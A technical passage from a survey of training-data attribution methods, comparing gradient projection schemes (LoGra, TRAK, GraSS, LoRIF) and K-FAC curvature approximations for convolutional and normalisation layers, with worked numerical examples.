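Projection also changes which form is smaller. With k_i and k_o in place of N_i and N_o, the storage threshold becomes k_ik_o/(k_i + k_o), which is 32 for a 64×64 projection. Liu, Zhou and colleagues recommend materialising projected gradients, since realistic texts have far more than 32 tokens. This advice also holds for most convolutional layers, but not for the late one, which has only 16 positions, so its projected gradient takes 2,048 numbers as factors and 4,096 as a matrix.

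### Projecting the whole gradient at once

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), which describes an older method, ignores layer structure. It treats the trained network as if it were linear in its parameters, which reduces attribution to logistic regression, a problem with a known solution. Each example's input vector is its gradient, concatenated across all layers and shortened by a single random projection. Convolutions therefore need no special treatment, and neither does the learned scale of a normalisation layer, which LoGra's two matrices cannot handle because its gradient is not an outer product.

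This generality requires more computation, because one must first form the full gradient, and a dense random matrix then multiplies each entry k times. For the late layer alone, projecting to 4,096 numbers takes 9.7 billion multiplications, about 1,800 times as many as LoGra. For a network with 4.83 million parameters, the matrix would hold about 20 billion numbers, or 79 gigabytes.

TRAK's software therefore uses the fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform (FJLT), a structured random projection that needs no stored matrix. The transform's running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, which is manageable for a small image classifier. Choe and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried TRAK on models with more than a billion parameters.

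In return, a dense projection distorts less for the same number of outputs. If the gradient is a single outer product and all the random entries are Gaussian, LoGra with two 64-row matrices estimates the gradient's squared length with a standard error of about 25%, because the errors of the two short projections multiply. A dense projection to the same 4,096 numbers has a standard error of about 2%. The gap narrows when the positions of a convolution contribute different directions. If the gradient is spread evenly over 16 orthogonal outer products, LoGra's error falls to about 7%.

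But the number of outputs is rarely the same. TRAK keeps k numbers for the entire network, whereas LoGra keeps 4,096 for every layer, or 32,768 in a network with eight convolutional layers. Choe and colleagues attribute part of LoGra's advantage over TRAK to this larger number of outputs. However, TRAK's single curvature matrix includes interactions between layers, which a layer-by-layer method discards.

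Neither method has a guarantee for the full influence score. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the standard result on random projections, covers distances and dot products between gradients. Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025) point out in *GRASS* that it does not cover products in which the inverse curvature matrix sits between the two gradients. Multiplying by the curvature matrix can move a vector out of the projected subspace, and the small matrix does not capture the component outside it.

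To reduce this loss, LoGra can use the leading eigenvectors of K-FAC's two matrices, A and S, as the rows of P_i and P_o instead of random rows. This keeps roughly the directions of highest curvature. It worked better than random rows on ResNet-9 but worse on GPT-2. Choe and colleagues suspect that the GPT-2 result was due to their version of K-FAC, which ignored weight sharing. The gain on ResNet-9 is a little surprising, since Wang and colleagues found that low-curvature directions contribute much of the accuracy on image data.

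### Masks and sparse projections

GraSS, the method of Hu and colleagues, speeds up the projection of a whole gradient in two steps:

1. A mask keeps k' of the gradient's entries and drops the rest.
2. A sparse projection assigns each surviving entry a random sign and adds it to one randomly chosen slot out of k.

Suppose the mask reduces (3, 0, −1, 2, 0, 4) to (3, −1, 2, 4). If the signs are +, −, +, − and the slots are 1, 2, 2, 1, the result is (3 − 4, 1 + 2) = (−1, 3). Each surviving entry is added once, so the work depends on k', not on k or the size of the network.

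The mask can be random or selective. A selective mask uses a small optimisation to search for the entries whose dot products best reproduce those of the full gradients. Random masking worked surprisingly well on a small fully connected network trained on MNIST. With 8,192 entries, a random mask alone reached an LDS of 0.432, against 0.435 for a dense Gaussian projection. Hu and colleagues say they have no theory for why random masking works so well.

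They also justify the sparse projection by the many zeros in per-example gradients, which arise because activation functions such as ReLU set negative values to zero. This argument is weaker for convolutions. Each entry of a kernel's gradient is a sum over all positions, and a sum of 1,024 terms is unlikely to be zero, since the terms would have to cancel or all be zero. Hu and colleagues note that averaging over a batch removes the zeros in the same way. The mask's savings remain because they don't depend on zeros.

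FactGraSS is the version for linear layers, and it avoids building the full gradient:

1. It masks the input factor and the output-gradient factor, keeping k' entries of each.
2. It forms the small k'×k' gradient from the masked factors.
3. It applies the sparse projection to that small gradient.

The order matters because the sparse projection is slow on a GPU when it has few output slots. Replacing LoGra's two short projections with sparse ones made compression on GPT-2 about six times slower. Building the small gradient first gives the sparse projection enough output slots to run efficiently. In the experiments, k' was twice the side length of the final matrix, so a 64×64 matrix was computed from a 128×128 gradient.

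Hu and colleagues tested the two methods on different architectures. Every method in the table uses a selective mask. In the GraSS rows, k is 8,192 for the whole network, and in the FactGraSS row it is 4,096 per layer. The times cover only compression.

| Model | Method | LDS | Time | Comparison method | Its LDS | Its time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, two-class CIFAR images | GraSS | 0.458 | 0.29 s | FJLT | 0.475 | 81.9 s |
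| Music Transformer, piano recordings | GraSS | 0.339 | 2.7 s | FJLT | 0.401 | 269.9 s |
| GPT-2 small, WikiText | FactGraSS | 0.238 | 6.3 s | LoGra | 0.234 | 22.2 s |

On the convolutional network, GraSS cut compression time by a factor of about 280 and reduced LDS by only 0.017, which is a good tradeoff. It reduced LDS more on the Music Transformer. Each GraSS score uses TRAK with ten separately trained models, so those rows aren't comparable with the GPT-2 row. On Llama-3.1-8B, FactGraSS compressed 2.7 times as many tokens per second as LoGra, but computing and saving the gradients was only about 18% faster overall, because the forward and backward passes take most of the time.

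The ResNet-9 result was obtained with GraSS, which treats a convolution's gradient as an unstructured list of numbers. Hu and colleagues present FactGraSS for linear layers only, but the algebra would allow an extension to convolutions. Masking every patch and every output gradient, then summing the outer products, gives exactly the corresponding submatrix of the kernel's gradient. For the late layer, with k' = 128, this takes about 0.26 million multiplications, compared with LoGra's 5.3 million. The first layer would again need an exception, because it has only 27 inputs, fewer than the 128 the mask would keep.

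GraSS could also avoid computing the full gradient. Liu, Zhou and colleagues observe that the gradient's entry in row r and column c is Σ_t g_{t,r} a_{t,c}, so one can compute only the entries that the mask keeps. In the early layer, computing 4,096 entries would take 4.2 million multiplications instead of 75.5 million.

### Storing a low-rank version

*LoRIF* adds a stage after LoGra. It replaces each projected gradient, a matrix with k_o rows and k_i columns, with its best rank-c approximation, found with a few rounds of power iteration. Storing this approximation takes c(k_i + k_o) numbers instead of k_ik_o. For a 64×64 projection and c = 1, that is 128 numbers instead of 4,096.

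The storage saved is meant to allow a larger projection. On GPT-2 small, LoRIF with c = 1 reached an LDS of 0.207 using 16.6 gibibytes, while LoGra needed 143.7 gibibytes to reach 0.214. FactGraSS, which *LoRIF* tested at the same 16.6 gibibytes, scored 0.097. The rank-one step still loses a lot of information. Storing the full projected gradients instead, with the same projection size and curvature treatment, raised LoRIF's score to 0.353 but took 2,298 gibibytes.

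This compression depends on per-example gradients being close to low rank, and how close they are varies between models. In GPT-2 small and OLMo-3-7B, a rank-one matrix captured 30 to 39% of a projected gradient's squared size, and a rank-four matrix 49 to 68%. In Apertus-70B the ranges were 55 to 74% and 77 to 94%. *LoRIF* attributes this concentration to the strong correlation between different tokens' contributions.

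All of these measurements come from the attention and multilayer perceptron layers of language models. *LoRIF* did not test convolutional gradients, so it is unclear whether they compress as well. Neighbouring 3×3 patches share six of their nine pixels when the kernel moves one pixel at a time, which suggests that their contributions to the gradient are correlated. However, the shared pixels occupy different entries of the two patch vectors, so the vectors are similar only where the image or feature map is smooth. A late layer with 16 positions has a gradient of rank at most 16, but an early layer's gradient can reach the full rank of its projection. It would be unwise to use LoRIF on a convolutional network without first checking the singular values of a few hundred per-image kernel gradients, which would show whether c = 1 is reasonable for that network.

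## Convolutional layers: approximating the curvature

An exact gradient for every image does not give an exact curvature matrix. G averages the product of each gradient with itself, and a convolution's gradient is a sum over positions. Squaring a sum produces cross-terms: (x + y)² contains 2xy as well as x² and y². For a layer with T positions, the block of G is

E[Σ_t Σ_s a_t a_sᵀ ⊗ g_t g_sᵀ]

where t and s both run over the positions of the same image, and E again averages over training inputs and sampled labels.

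Each of the T² terms is a Kronecker product, but their sum generally is not. For example, diag(1, 0) ⊗ diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) ⊗ diag(0, 1) add up to diag(1, 0, 0, 1). The Kronecker product of diag(p₁, p₂) and diag(q₁, q₂) has the diagonal (p₁q₁, p₁q₂, p₂q₁, p₂q₂), so the product of its first and last entries equals the product of its middle two. For diag(1, 0, 0, 1), these products are 1 and 0, so no choice of p and q produces this matrix.

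For a dataset of one example, K-FAC is exact in a linear layer that receives one vector per example, but it may not be exact in a convolutional layer, because a single image contributes T² terms.

Grosse and Martens (2016), in *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers*, use the second convolutional layer of AlexNet as their running example. It has 48 input channels, 128 output channels, 5×5 kernels and 27×27 output positions. With biases, that makes 153,728 parameters, so the layer's block has 23.6 billion entries. (Grosse and Martens print 60.5 billion because they multiplied out the weights incorrectly.) A single Kronecker product would need a 1,201×1,201 matrix and a 128×128 matrix, or about 1.5 million numbers. But the exact block is a sum of 729² = 531,441 such products.

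### From half a million products to one

Grosse and Martens reach a single product by way of three assumptions.

They begin with the assumption K-FAC already makes in linear layers, that inputs and output gradients are statistically independent. This splits each average in two:

Σ_t Σ_s E[a_t a_sᵀ] ⊗ E[g_t g_sᵀ]

All 531,441 products are still there.

Spatial homogeneity is the assumption that the average product of two values depends only on the offset between their positions. E[g_t g_sᵀ] then becomes a function Γ(s − t), and all pairs of positions with the same offset share one output-gradient matrix. A 27×27 grid has 53² = 2,809 different offsets, so this assumption reduces the number of products to 2,809.

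The last assumption is that output gradients at different positions are uncorrelated. Because the labels come from the model's own predictions, each output gradient averages to zero, so "uncorrelated" means that Γ is zero for every offset except 0. Only the pairs with t = s survive:

G ≈ E[Σ_t a_t a_tᵀ] ⊗ (1/T) E[Σ_t g_t g_tᵀ]

Homogeneity makes E[g_t g_tᵀ] the same at every position, so the natural estimate is an average over positions, which gives the factor 1/T. The remaining steps, including the inverse, are the same as for a linear layer.

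The input factor keeps the correlations between pixels within a patch. Under homogeneity, one could build it from a table of pixel correlations at each offset, multiplied by the number of positions at which both kernel weights meet real pixels rather than padding. Grosse and Martens found that estimating this table from data could produce negative eigenvalues, which made training diverge. Assuming that every pair of weights meets real pixels at all T positions avoids this problem, but it gave very inaccurate matrices in higher layers. On a 4×4 feature map, for example, opposite corners of a 3×3 kernel both lie inside the map at only 4 of the 16 positions. Grosse and Martens therefore multiply the unfolded patches directly, which counts the borders correctly and never gives a negative eigenvalue.

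### Max-pooling and average pooling

Grosse and Martens consider the homogeneity assumption fairly harmless, because anyone who chooses a convolution has already assumed that position matters little. The assumption that output gradients at different positions are uncorrelated looks much stronger, so they tested it on two networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The correlations were very weak in almost every layer, but modest in the last convolutional layer of the CIFAR-10 network.

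The explanation was max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window of the feature map. The gradient is zero everywhere else in the window, so two neighbours rarely both have nonzero gradients. When Grosse and Martens retrained with average pooling instead, the correlations became much stronger.

Many later image classifiers, including the standard ResNets, average the last feature map over all its positions, so the best evidence for the assumption comes from a kind of network that has become less typical.

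Max-pooling also violates the assumption that inputs and output gradients are independent, a problem these measurements could not reveal. It sends the gradient to the position with the largest value, so the size of the output gradient depends on the input there. Grosse and Martens rely on the original K-FAC work to justify this assumption, but that work studied fully connected networks.

Inputs at nearby positions correlate very strongly, unlike output gradients. Treating the inputs as uncorrelated would simplify the input factor further, but Grosse and Martens argue that it would discard a lot of information. Photographs vary mostly at coarse scales, so the curvature can be much larger for smooth kernel patterns than for finely varying ones.

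### K-FAC-expand and K-FAC-reduce

*Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues, 2023) treats convolution as one of several kinds of layer that apply one matrix at T positions. The others include the linear layers of a transformer and many layers of graph networks. The cross-terms arise in all of them, and the paper gives two simple ways to recover a single Kronecker product.

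K-FAC-expand treats the N examples with T positions each as if they were NT separate examples:

A = (1/T) E[Σ_t a_t a_tᵀ],  S = E[Σ_t g_t g_tᵀ]

This is the approximation of Grosse and Martens with the 1/T moved from one factor to the other, which leaves the product unchanged.

K-FAC-reduce combines the positions within each example first. It averages the inputs, adds up the output gradients, and then proceeds as if the layer had received a single vector:

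A = (1/T²) E[(Σ_t a_t)(Σ_t a_t)ᵀ],  S = E[(Σ_t g_t)(Σ_t g_t)ᵀ]

K-FAC-reduce in effect replaces each image's gradient with (1/T)(Σ_t g_t)(Σ_t a_t)ᵀ. Apart from the factor 1/T, this is the same product of summed output gradients and summed patches that gave a wrong gradient in the earlier one-dimensional example. It is used only to estimate curvature, so the training and query gradients in the influence score can remain exact.

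Both forms are exact in suitable linear networks trained with squared error. For K-FAC-expand, the loss must have a separate term for each position, and the model's output at a position must depend only on the layer's output at that position. Every position of every example must also make the same contribution to S. A stack of linear layers applied to each token separately meets these conditions. Attention violates them by mixing tokens, and a later 3×3 convolution violates them by mixing neighbouring pixels.

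For K-FAC-reduce, the loss must have one term per example, and the model's output must respond the same way to the layer's output at every position. The resulting contribution to S must again not vary between examples. A linear network that sums or averages over positions before the loss satisfies these conditions, but one that uses a weighted sum with unequal weights does not.

Eschenhagen and colleagues state that K-FAC-reduce is exact for linear convolutional networks with average pooling, while the approximation of Grosse and Martens is not. With zero padding, K-FAC-reduce is no longer strictly exact if a later kernel is wider than one pixel, because pixels at the edge then feed into fewer outputs than pixels in the middle.

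An image classifier has one loss term per image, so K-FAC-reduce is the better choice in theory. But the theory assumes a linear network, which real classifiers are not, and Eschenhagen and colleagues stress that either form can be applied to any of these networks. Their formulas show that neither form is exact even for a simplified attention layer without its usual nonlinearity.

### One weight at two positions

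The smallest case is a single weight applied at two positions of one example, with inputs 1 and 3. If both output gradients are 1, the weight's gradient is 1 + 3 = 4, and the true curvature is 4² = 16.

K-FAC-expand multiplies the average squared input, (1 + 9)/2 = 5, by the sum of the squared output gradients, 1 + 1 = 2. The result, 10, omits the cross-term, 2·1·3 = 6. K-FAC-reduce multiplies the square of the average input, 2² = 4, by the square of the summed output gradient, 2² = 4, which gives 16.

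If the output gradients are instead 1 and −1, the weight's gradient becomes 1 − 3 = −2, so the true curvature is 4. K-FAC-expand still gives 10, because squaring removes the sign. K-FAC-reduce gives 0, because it sums the output gradients before squaring, and they cancel.

| Output gradients | True curvature | K-FAC-expand | K-FAC-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 16 | 10 | 16 |
| (1, −1) | 4 | 10 | 0 |
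| (1, 1) in half the examples, (1, −1) in the other half | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| (0, 1) | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The third row shows the effect of assuming uncorrelated output gradients. Across the dataset, the cross-term is +6 as often as −6 and averages to zero, so K-FAC-expand is right on average even though it is wrong for every example.

Global average pooling produces the first row. If the layer's outputs go straight into an average over all positions, the output gradients are the same at every position. The cross-terms then all have the same sign wherever the inputs do, and their number grows with T². In the extreme case where the inputs are also equal at every position, the true curvature is T times the K-FAC-expand estimate, a factor of 16 for a 4×4 feature map and 1,024 for a 32×32 one.

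Real networks usually have a ReLU between the convolution and the pooling, and it sets the gradient to zero wherever the convolution's output is negative. Within each channel, the output gradients are then equal at some positions and zero at the rest, so neither form is exact.

The last row corresponds to max-pooling with a positive weight, which passes on only the output from the larger input. Both forms underestimate the curvature because they spread the gradient over both positions, although the gradient always goes to the position with input 3.

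Underestimating the curvature can distort an influence score far more than overestimating it, because the score divides by the curvature plus damping. In the second row, with a damping of 0.01, the correct multiplier is 1/4.01, or about 0.25. K-FAC-expand gives about 0.1, while K-FAC-reduce gives 1/0.01 = 100, which is about 400 times too large.

### What averaging does to a kernel

Underestimation is a greater danger for convolutions than the scalar example suggests. K-FAC-reduce averages all the patches of an image. With a 3×3 kernel on a 32×32 feature map, the average patch has nine entries per channel. Each entry is computed from between 961 and 1,024 of the same 1,024 pixels, so all nine are nearly equal.

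K-FAC-reduce therefore assigns substantial curvature to changing all nine weights together but almost none to changing one relative to another, even though differences between neighbouring weights make a kernel respond to edges. If a feature map is about equally bright throughout, the curvature it assigns to raising the middle weight while lowering its right-hand neighbour is about 4,000 times smaller than for raising both.

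In a linear network with average pooling, this is correct. The response of an edge filter, averaged over a whole image, is close to zero, so such a change hardly affects the output. With a ReLU, the argument fails because the negative responses are discarded and no longer cancel the positive ones. An influence score computed with K-FAC-reduce would then magnify these directions, limited only by damping. Wang and colleagues found that directions of low curvature contribute much of the accuracy on image data, so a large error in these directions matters.

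K-FAC-expand does not have this problem, because it squares each patch before averaging. It looks like the safer choice for image classifiers with ordinary nonlinearities, even though the form of the loss favours K-FAC-reduce. This conclusion is based only on the algebra, because Eschenhagen and colleagues did not compute influence scores.

### Where the factor of T goes

A constant-factor error in each layer's curvature can change the ranking, because the total score is a sum over layers and the factor depends on T, which differs between layers in a convolutional network. In a network with only one layer, the error would multiply every score by the same number and leave the ranking unchanged, apart from a change in the effective damping.

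Leaving out the 1/T in K-FAC-expand makes a layer's curvature T times too large and, without damping, its contribution to the score T times too small. Two of the layers compared earlier have T = 1,024 and T = 16, so the omission shrinks the early layer's contribution 64 times more than the late layer's. This can change how training images rank. Suppose that with the 1/T included, image X scores 8 through the early layer and 1 through the late one, for a total of 9, while image Y scores 1 and 4, for a total of 5. Without the 1/T, X gets 8/1,024 + 1/16 = 0.07 and Y gets 1/1,024 + 4/16 = 0.25, so Y ranks above X.

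Multiplying G by T also changes the effective damping. Inverting TG + λI is the same as inverting G + (λ/T)I and then dividing the result by T, so a damping of 0.01 acts like 0.00001 in the early layer and 0.0006 in the late one.

Leaving out the 1/T can be correct. Eschenhagen and colleagues note that earlier work on transformers, including the language-model study by Grosse and colleagues, omitted it, and they suggest that this may be more accurate when positions influence one another. Average pooling is an extreme case that supports them, because the larger value is exactly right there. Which convention is closer to the correct constant depends on how strongly the contributions from different positions agree, and this can vary from layer to layer. The choice hardly changes the balance between layers in a language model, where T is nearly constant, but it can determine which layers matter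 in an image classifier.

Eschenhagen and colleagues' printed code for K-FAC-reduce averages the inputs and sums the output gradients. Averaging both by mistake would make the curvature T² times too small, a factor of about a million in the early layer and 256 in the late one.

If examples differ in their number of positions, where the constant is placed also determines how much each example counts in A and in S. For graphs of different sizes, Eschenhagen and colleagues divide both sums by √T so that the reweighting is split between the two matrices. The same problem arises with networks that accept images of any size.

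### What EK-FAC can repair

EK-FAC removes most of these errors of scale. For an eigenvector v of A and an eigenvector u of S, its corrected eigenvalue is

E[(Σ_t (u·g_t)(v·a_t))²]

The correction sums over positions before squaring, which restores the cross-terms. In the one-weight case, it recovers the true values, 16 and 4. The constants in A and S no longer matter, because multiplying a matrix by a number does not change its eigenvectors. The missing 1/T, the mean taken twice and the vanishing curvature of K-FAC-reduce no longer affect the diagonal.

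This works only if the code sums each image's gradient over positions before squaring. Squaring each position's contribution before summing would repeat K-FAC-expand's error. With inputs 1 and 3 and output gradients of 1, the result would again be 10.

The eigenvalue correction doesn't change the eigenvectors. For example, a kernel might have two weights, one output channel and two positions, with patches (2, 0) and (0, 1) and an output gradient of 1 at both positions. The kernel's gradient is then (2, 1), and its true curvature matrix has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1). K-FAC-expand gives diag(4, 1), whose eigenvectors are the coordinate axes. The true curvature along those axes is 4 and 1, which are already K-FAC-expand's eigenvalues, so the correction leaves the approximation unchanged.

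EK-FAC still omits the off-diagonal 2. Along the direction (1, −2), the true curvature is 0 because the gradient has no component there, but EK-FAC gives 1.6. Along (2, 1), the true value is 5 and EK-FAC gives 3.4. K-FAC-reduce gets the whole matrix right in this case because the output gradients are equal. The choice between the two forms therefore still matters after the correction, since it determines the axes along which EK-FAC measures curvature.

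Wang and colleagues report that the eigenvalue correction gives better influence estimates than plain K-FAC. But the correction works within one layer at a time, so it cannot restore the curvature between layers that K-FAC leaves out.

### Speed and training experiments

One argument for K-FAC-reduce is that it is faster. To form A, K-FAC-expand takes the outer product of each patch with itself, which requires T·N_i² multiplications per image. This is 340 million in the early layer and, by coincidence, also in the late one. K-FAC-reduce averages the patches first and needs only one such product, so it takes about a third of a million multiplications in the early layer and 21 million in the late one, plus the additions for the average.

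Computing the average patch does not require unfolding. Summing Dangel's arrays of zeros and ones over positions first leaves a small table to apply directly to the image. In the early layer, this avoids building 589,824 numbers per image to obtain an average patch of 576 numbers. Eschenhagen and colleagues report that Dangel's tensor-network method makes K-FAC-reduce about 4.5 times faster than unfolding does.

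Even with ordinary unfolding, K-FAC-reduce was faster than K-FAC-expand in their test on a Wide ResNet, a convolutional classifier with extra channels. One training step on 1,024 images took 0.63 seconds with K-FAC-reduce and 1.36 seconds with K-FAC-expand, which ran out of memory at 2,048 images. This advantage matters less for attribution, because one fits the factors only once per trained model.

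Most of the experimental evidence for both forms is that they speed up training. On CIFAR-10, Grosse and Martens reached 19% test error in 3 minutes, while carefully tuned stochastic gradient descent took 9. Eschenhagen and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet to a fixed accuracy in about 87,000 steps with K-FAC-expand and 93,000 with K-FAC-reduce, while a well-tuned standard optimiser took 122,000. On a graph network, both forms needed about half as many steps as the standard method. The two forms differed little.

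These results do not test attribution. An optimiser can correct a poor step with the next one, and tuning can hide errors of scale. If the curvature is ten times too large in every layer, raising both the damping and the learning rate tenfold gives exactly the same step. In the graph experiment, the best settings for K-FAC-expand had 17 times the learning rate and 14 times the damping of the best settings for K-FAC-reduce. Fifteen random trials per method are too few to be conclusive, but this is what one would expect if tuning had compensated for a difference in scale.

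K-FAC may speed up training for reasons other than approximating G well. Eschenhagen and colleagues cite Frederik Benzing's 2022 argument that K-FAC, with a common form of damping, behaves like gradient descent on a network's neurons instead of its weights. If so, good training results are only weak evidence that K-FAC's inverse is accurate.

One of their experiments depends more directly on the curvature matrix, using it to choose the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) separately for each layer of a Wide ResNet. Here the two forms did differ. K-FAC-reduce halved the time per update, but K-FAC-expand gave a lower test loss, 0.42 against 0.70 without data augmentation and 0.24 against 0.35 with it. K-FAC-expand was more accurate without augmentation, at 88.9% against 86.7%, but less accurate with it, at 92.5% against 93.5%. So K-FAC-reduce gave the worse test loss, even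 though in theory it suits the loss of an image classifier. This result may not carry over to influence scores, because the method uses the curvature matrix through its determinant, which depends only on the eigenvalues, while an influence score also depends on how the eigenvectors line up with two particular gradients.

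## Layer and group normalisation

Convolutions strain K-FAC's assumptions, but they still have a weight matrix to factorise. A normalisation layer has none, only a learned scale γ and a learned shift β for each feature. Let x̂ be the normalised input, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that (5, 1), for example, becomes (1, −1). The output for feature c at position t is

y_{t,c} = γ_c x̂_{t,c} + β_c

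Four common versions compute their statistics from a single example:

| Layer | Values behind each mean and standard deviation | Learned parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | All features of one token | A scale and a shift per feature, the same for every token |
| RMSNorm | All features of one token, without subtracting the mean | A scale per feature, usually no shift |
| GroupNorm | All pixels of a group of channels | A scale and a shift per channel, the same for every pixel |
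| InstanceNorm | All pixels of one channel | A scale and a shift per channel, the same for every pixel |

With layer or group normalisation, an example's loss does not depend on the rest of the batch, so its gradient is well defined. This is not true of batch normalisation, which shares its statistics across a batch.

### Gradients of scale and shift

The scale γ_c affects the loss only through the outputs of feature c, where it multiplies x̂_{t,c}. The shift β_c affects the same outputs and has a derivative of 1 at each of them. With g_{t,c} for the loss gradient at the output, the two gradients are

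∂L/∂γ_c = Σ_t g_{t,c} x̂_{t,c}  and  ∂L/∂β_c = Σ_t g_{t,c}

Suppose InstanceNorm has turned a channel's two pixels into 1 and −1, and the output gradients at those pixels are 2 and 1. Then the scale's gradient is 2 − 1 = 1 and the shift's is 2 + 1 = 3.

Both formulas are exact and take about one multiplication per feature and position. The code needs x̂, so a library that records only the layer's raw input has to normalise it again. Recovering x̂ from the output by subtracting β and dividing by γ fails for any feature where γ is 0.

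A layer with 512 channels has only 1,024 gradient entries per example, compared with 2.4 million for the late convolutional layer discussed earlier, so the gradients for 50,000 images take 205 megabytes. Storing x̂ and g separately would take 1,024 numbers for every position, so the factorised form never saves space here. To compare two examples, one sums each example's gradient over positions and then takes the dot product.

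### Why the linear-layer formula fails

The scale acts like a linear layer whose weight matrix has γ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Only the diagonal entries are parameters, so the linear-layer formula for dot products does not apply with x̂ as the input factor. That formula assumes a gradient g x̂ᵀ, which has an entry for every pair of features.

Take two examples with one position each. Both have the normalised input (1, −1), and their output gradients are (2, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying entry by entry gives the scale gradients (2, −1) and (1, −2), whose dot product is 2 + 2 = 4. The linear-layer formula gives (x̂·x̂')(g·g') = 2·4 = 8. The two outer products have the rows (2, −2), (1, −1) and (1, −1), (2, −2), and the extra 4 comes entirely from their off-diagonal entries. (The shift adds another 4 by either method.)

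With two features, LayerNorm can only produce (1, −1) or (−1, 1), so the formula is always off by a factor of 2 and the ranking doesn't change. With four features, the formula can give 0 when the true influence isn't 0. If the normalised inputs are (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), their dot product is 0, so the formula gives 0 for any output gradients. But if both output gradients are (1, 0, 0, 0), the true influence is 1. In a layer with 768 features, only one in 768 entries of the outer product corresponds to a real parameter.

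In dattri-LLM, Liu, Zhou and colleagues record normalisation layers in the same format as linear ones, with the normalised activation as the input factor and a column of ones for the shift. The library then multiplies the factors entry by entry. LoGra's two projections do not work on this product, so the library can project only the summed gradient, a form that its K-FAC and EK-FAC methods cannot use. This limitation matters little, because a gradient with two numbers per channel rarely needs compressing.

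Treating the scale and shift as a depthwise 1×1 convolution with a bias keeps the outer product. Each channel is then a separate layer with input (x̂, 1) and a single output, so its outer product has exactly two entries, one for the scale and one for the shift. K-FAC would work on such a layer, but the exact curvature for one channel is only a 2×2 matrix, so approximating it gains nothing.

### Diagonal, 2×2 blocks or the full matrix

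Liu, Serrà and colleagues use a diagonal curvature matrix for the scales and shifts. For 512 channels, it has 1,024 diagonal entries, each the average squared gradient of one parameter. The matrix ignores correlations between parameters, including the correlation between a channel's scale and shift, which can be strong.

Suppose a feature's normalised value x̂ is 1 in half the examples and 3 in the other half, while its output gradient is 1 or −1 at random. The averages of x̂² and x̂ are 5 and 2, so the curvature block for scale and shift has rows (5, 2) and (2, 1). If a training example has value 3, a query has value 1, and both have an output gradient of 1, their gradients for scale and shift are (3, 1) and (1, 1). The inverse block turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), whose dot product with (1, 1) is 0.

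The output γx̂ + β is a straight line in x̂, so it can fit data at two values of x̂ separately. Removing an example at x̂ = 3 therefore doesn't change the output at x̂ = 1, and the correct influence is zero. The diagonal matrix instead gives 3/5 + 1 = 1.6.

If the two values had been −1 and 1, the block would have been the identity matrix and a diagonal approximation would have been exact. BatchNorm and InstanceNorm centre every channel on 0, which tends to keep this correlation small. A diagonal approximation is riskier for LayerNorm, which only centres the features of a token as a group, so one feature can stay far from 0 in every example.

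The experiments that support simpler curvature matrices all used batch normalisation. *Large-Scale Distributed Second-Order Optimization Using Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Osawa, Tsuji and colleagues, 2018) compares training ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, with full and with diagonal blocks for the normalisation layers. Switching to diagonal blocks did not change the accuracy curve, and it reduced the memory for all the network's curvature matrices from 1,017 to 587 mebibytes. *Scalable and Practical Natural Gradient for Large-Scale Deep Learning* (2020), by largely the same group, uses a 2×2 block for each channel, which preserves the link between the channel's scale and shift. This takes 4c numbers for c channels instead of 4c², and the group again found no effect on accuracy.

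This is weak evidence for attribution because the channels were centred and because training results are a poor test of influence scores, as they were for convolutions. Both papers also estimated the blocks from the true labels, which Grosse and colleagues advise against.

Attribution also has less reason to simplify. It fits these matrices once per model, whereas a training optimiser has to rebuild and invert them many times and send them between as many as 1,024 GPUs. For 512 channels, the full block is 1,024×1,024, or about a million numbers, while K-FAC's input matrix for the late convolutional layer has 21 million. All of ResNet-50's full normalisation blocks together take 430 mebibytes, the difference between the two figures above. Attribution for an image classifier can therefore use full blocks, which include the correlations between channels that the 2×2 version drops. Fitting a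 full block requires more examples than the block has rows, because each example's gradient adds at most one to the rank.

In a large language model with 8,192 features and 160 RMSNorm layers, full blocks would take up 43 gigabytes. RMSNorm has no shifts, so the 2×2 blocks shrink to single numbers, which leaves the diagonal as the only compact option.

### How the size of the weights changes the damping

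Normalisation also affects the gradients and curvature of the layer before it. Let W be the weights of a linear layer or convolution whose output goes straight into a normalisation layer. Doubling W doubles every output, and with it their mean and standard deviation, so x̂ stays the same. For any positive α, then, f(αW) = f(W). Differentiating both sides with respect to α, at α = 1, gives

⟨W, ∇f(W)⟩ = 0

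so the gradient is always orthogonal to the weights.

For example, an input of 1 passed through the weights (3, 4) gives the outputs 3 and 4. Dividing these by their length, 5, as RMSNorm does up to a constant factor, makes the first normalised output 3/5. The gradient of that output with respect to the weights is (0.128, −0.096), which is orthogonal to the weights because 3·0.128 − 4·0.096 = 0.

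The same holds for every output of the network on every input, so rescaling W changes no prediction. W therefore lies in the null space of G, and G has no inverse. Damping makes the exact matrix invertible. The inverse multiplies any gradient component along W by 1/λ, which may be huge, but this has no effect because gradients have no component along W. K-FAC usually assigns some curvature to W, and because its eigenvectors need not align with W, the error also affects directions in which gradients do have components.

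A more practical problem is that the size of the weights changes the effect of damping. With the weights (6, 8) instead of (3, 4), the normalised output is the same but its gradient is (0.064, −0.048), half as large, because a step of fixed length now turns the weight vector through a smaller angle. In general, multiplying W by α divides gradients by α and G by α². The layer's contribution to the score becomes

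(∇f/α)ᵀ (G/α² + λI)⁻¹ (∇L/α) = ∇fᵀ (G + α²λI)⁻¹ ∇L

which is the original contribution with α²λ in place of λ. Take an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.1 and a damping of 0.01. The multiplier is 1/0.11, or about 9.1. If the layer's weights were ten times larger, the effective damping would be 1 and the multiplier would drop to 0.91. Because the total score adds up contributions from layers with different weight sizes, two networks that make identical predictions can rank the same training images differently.

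Setting the damping term λ to zero does not solve the problem. The original K-FAC paper, *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015), treats damping as essential for methods of this kind, partly because it compensates for errors in the approximate curvature.

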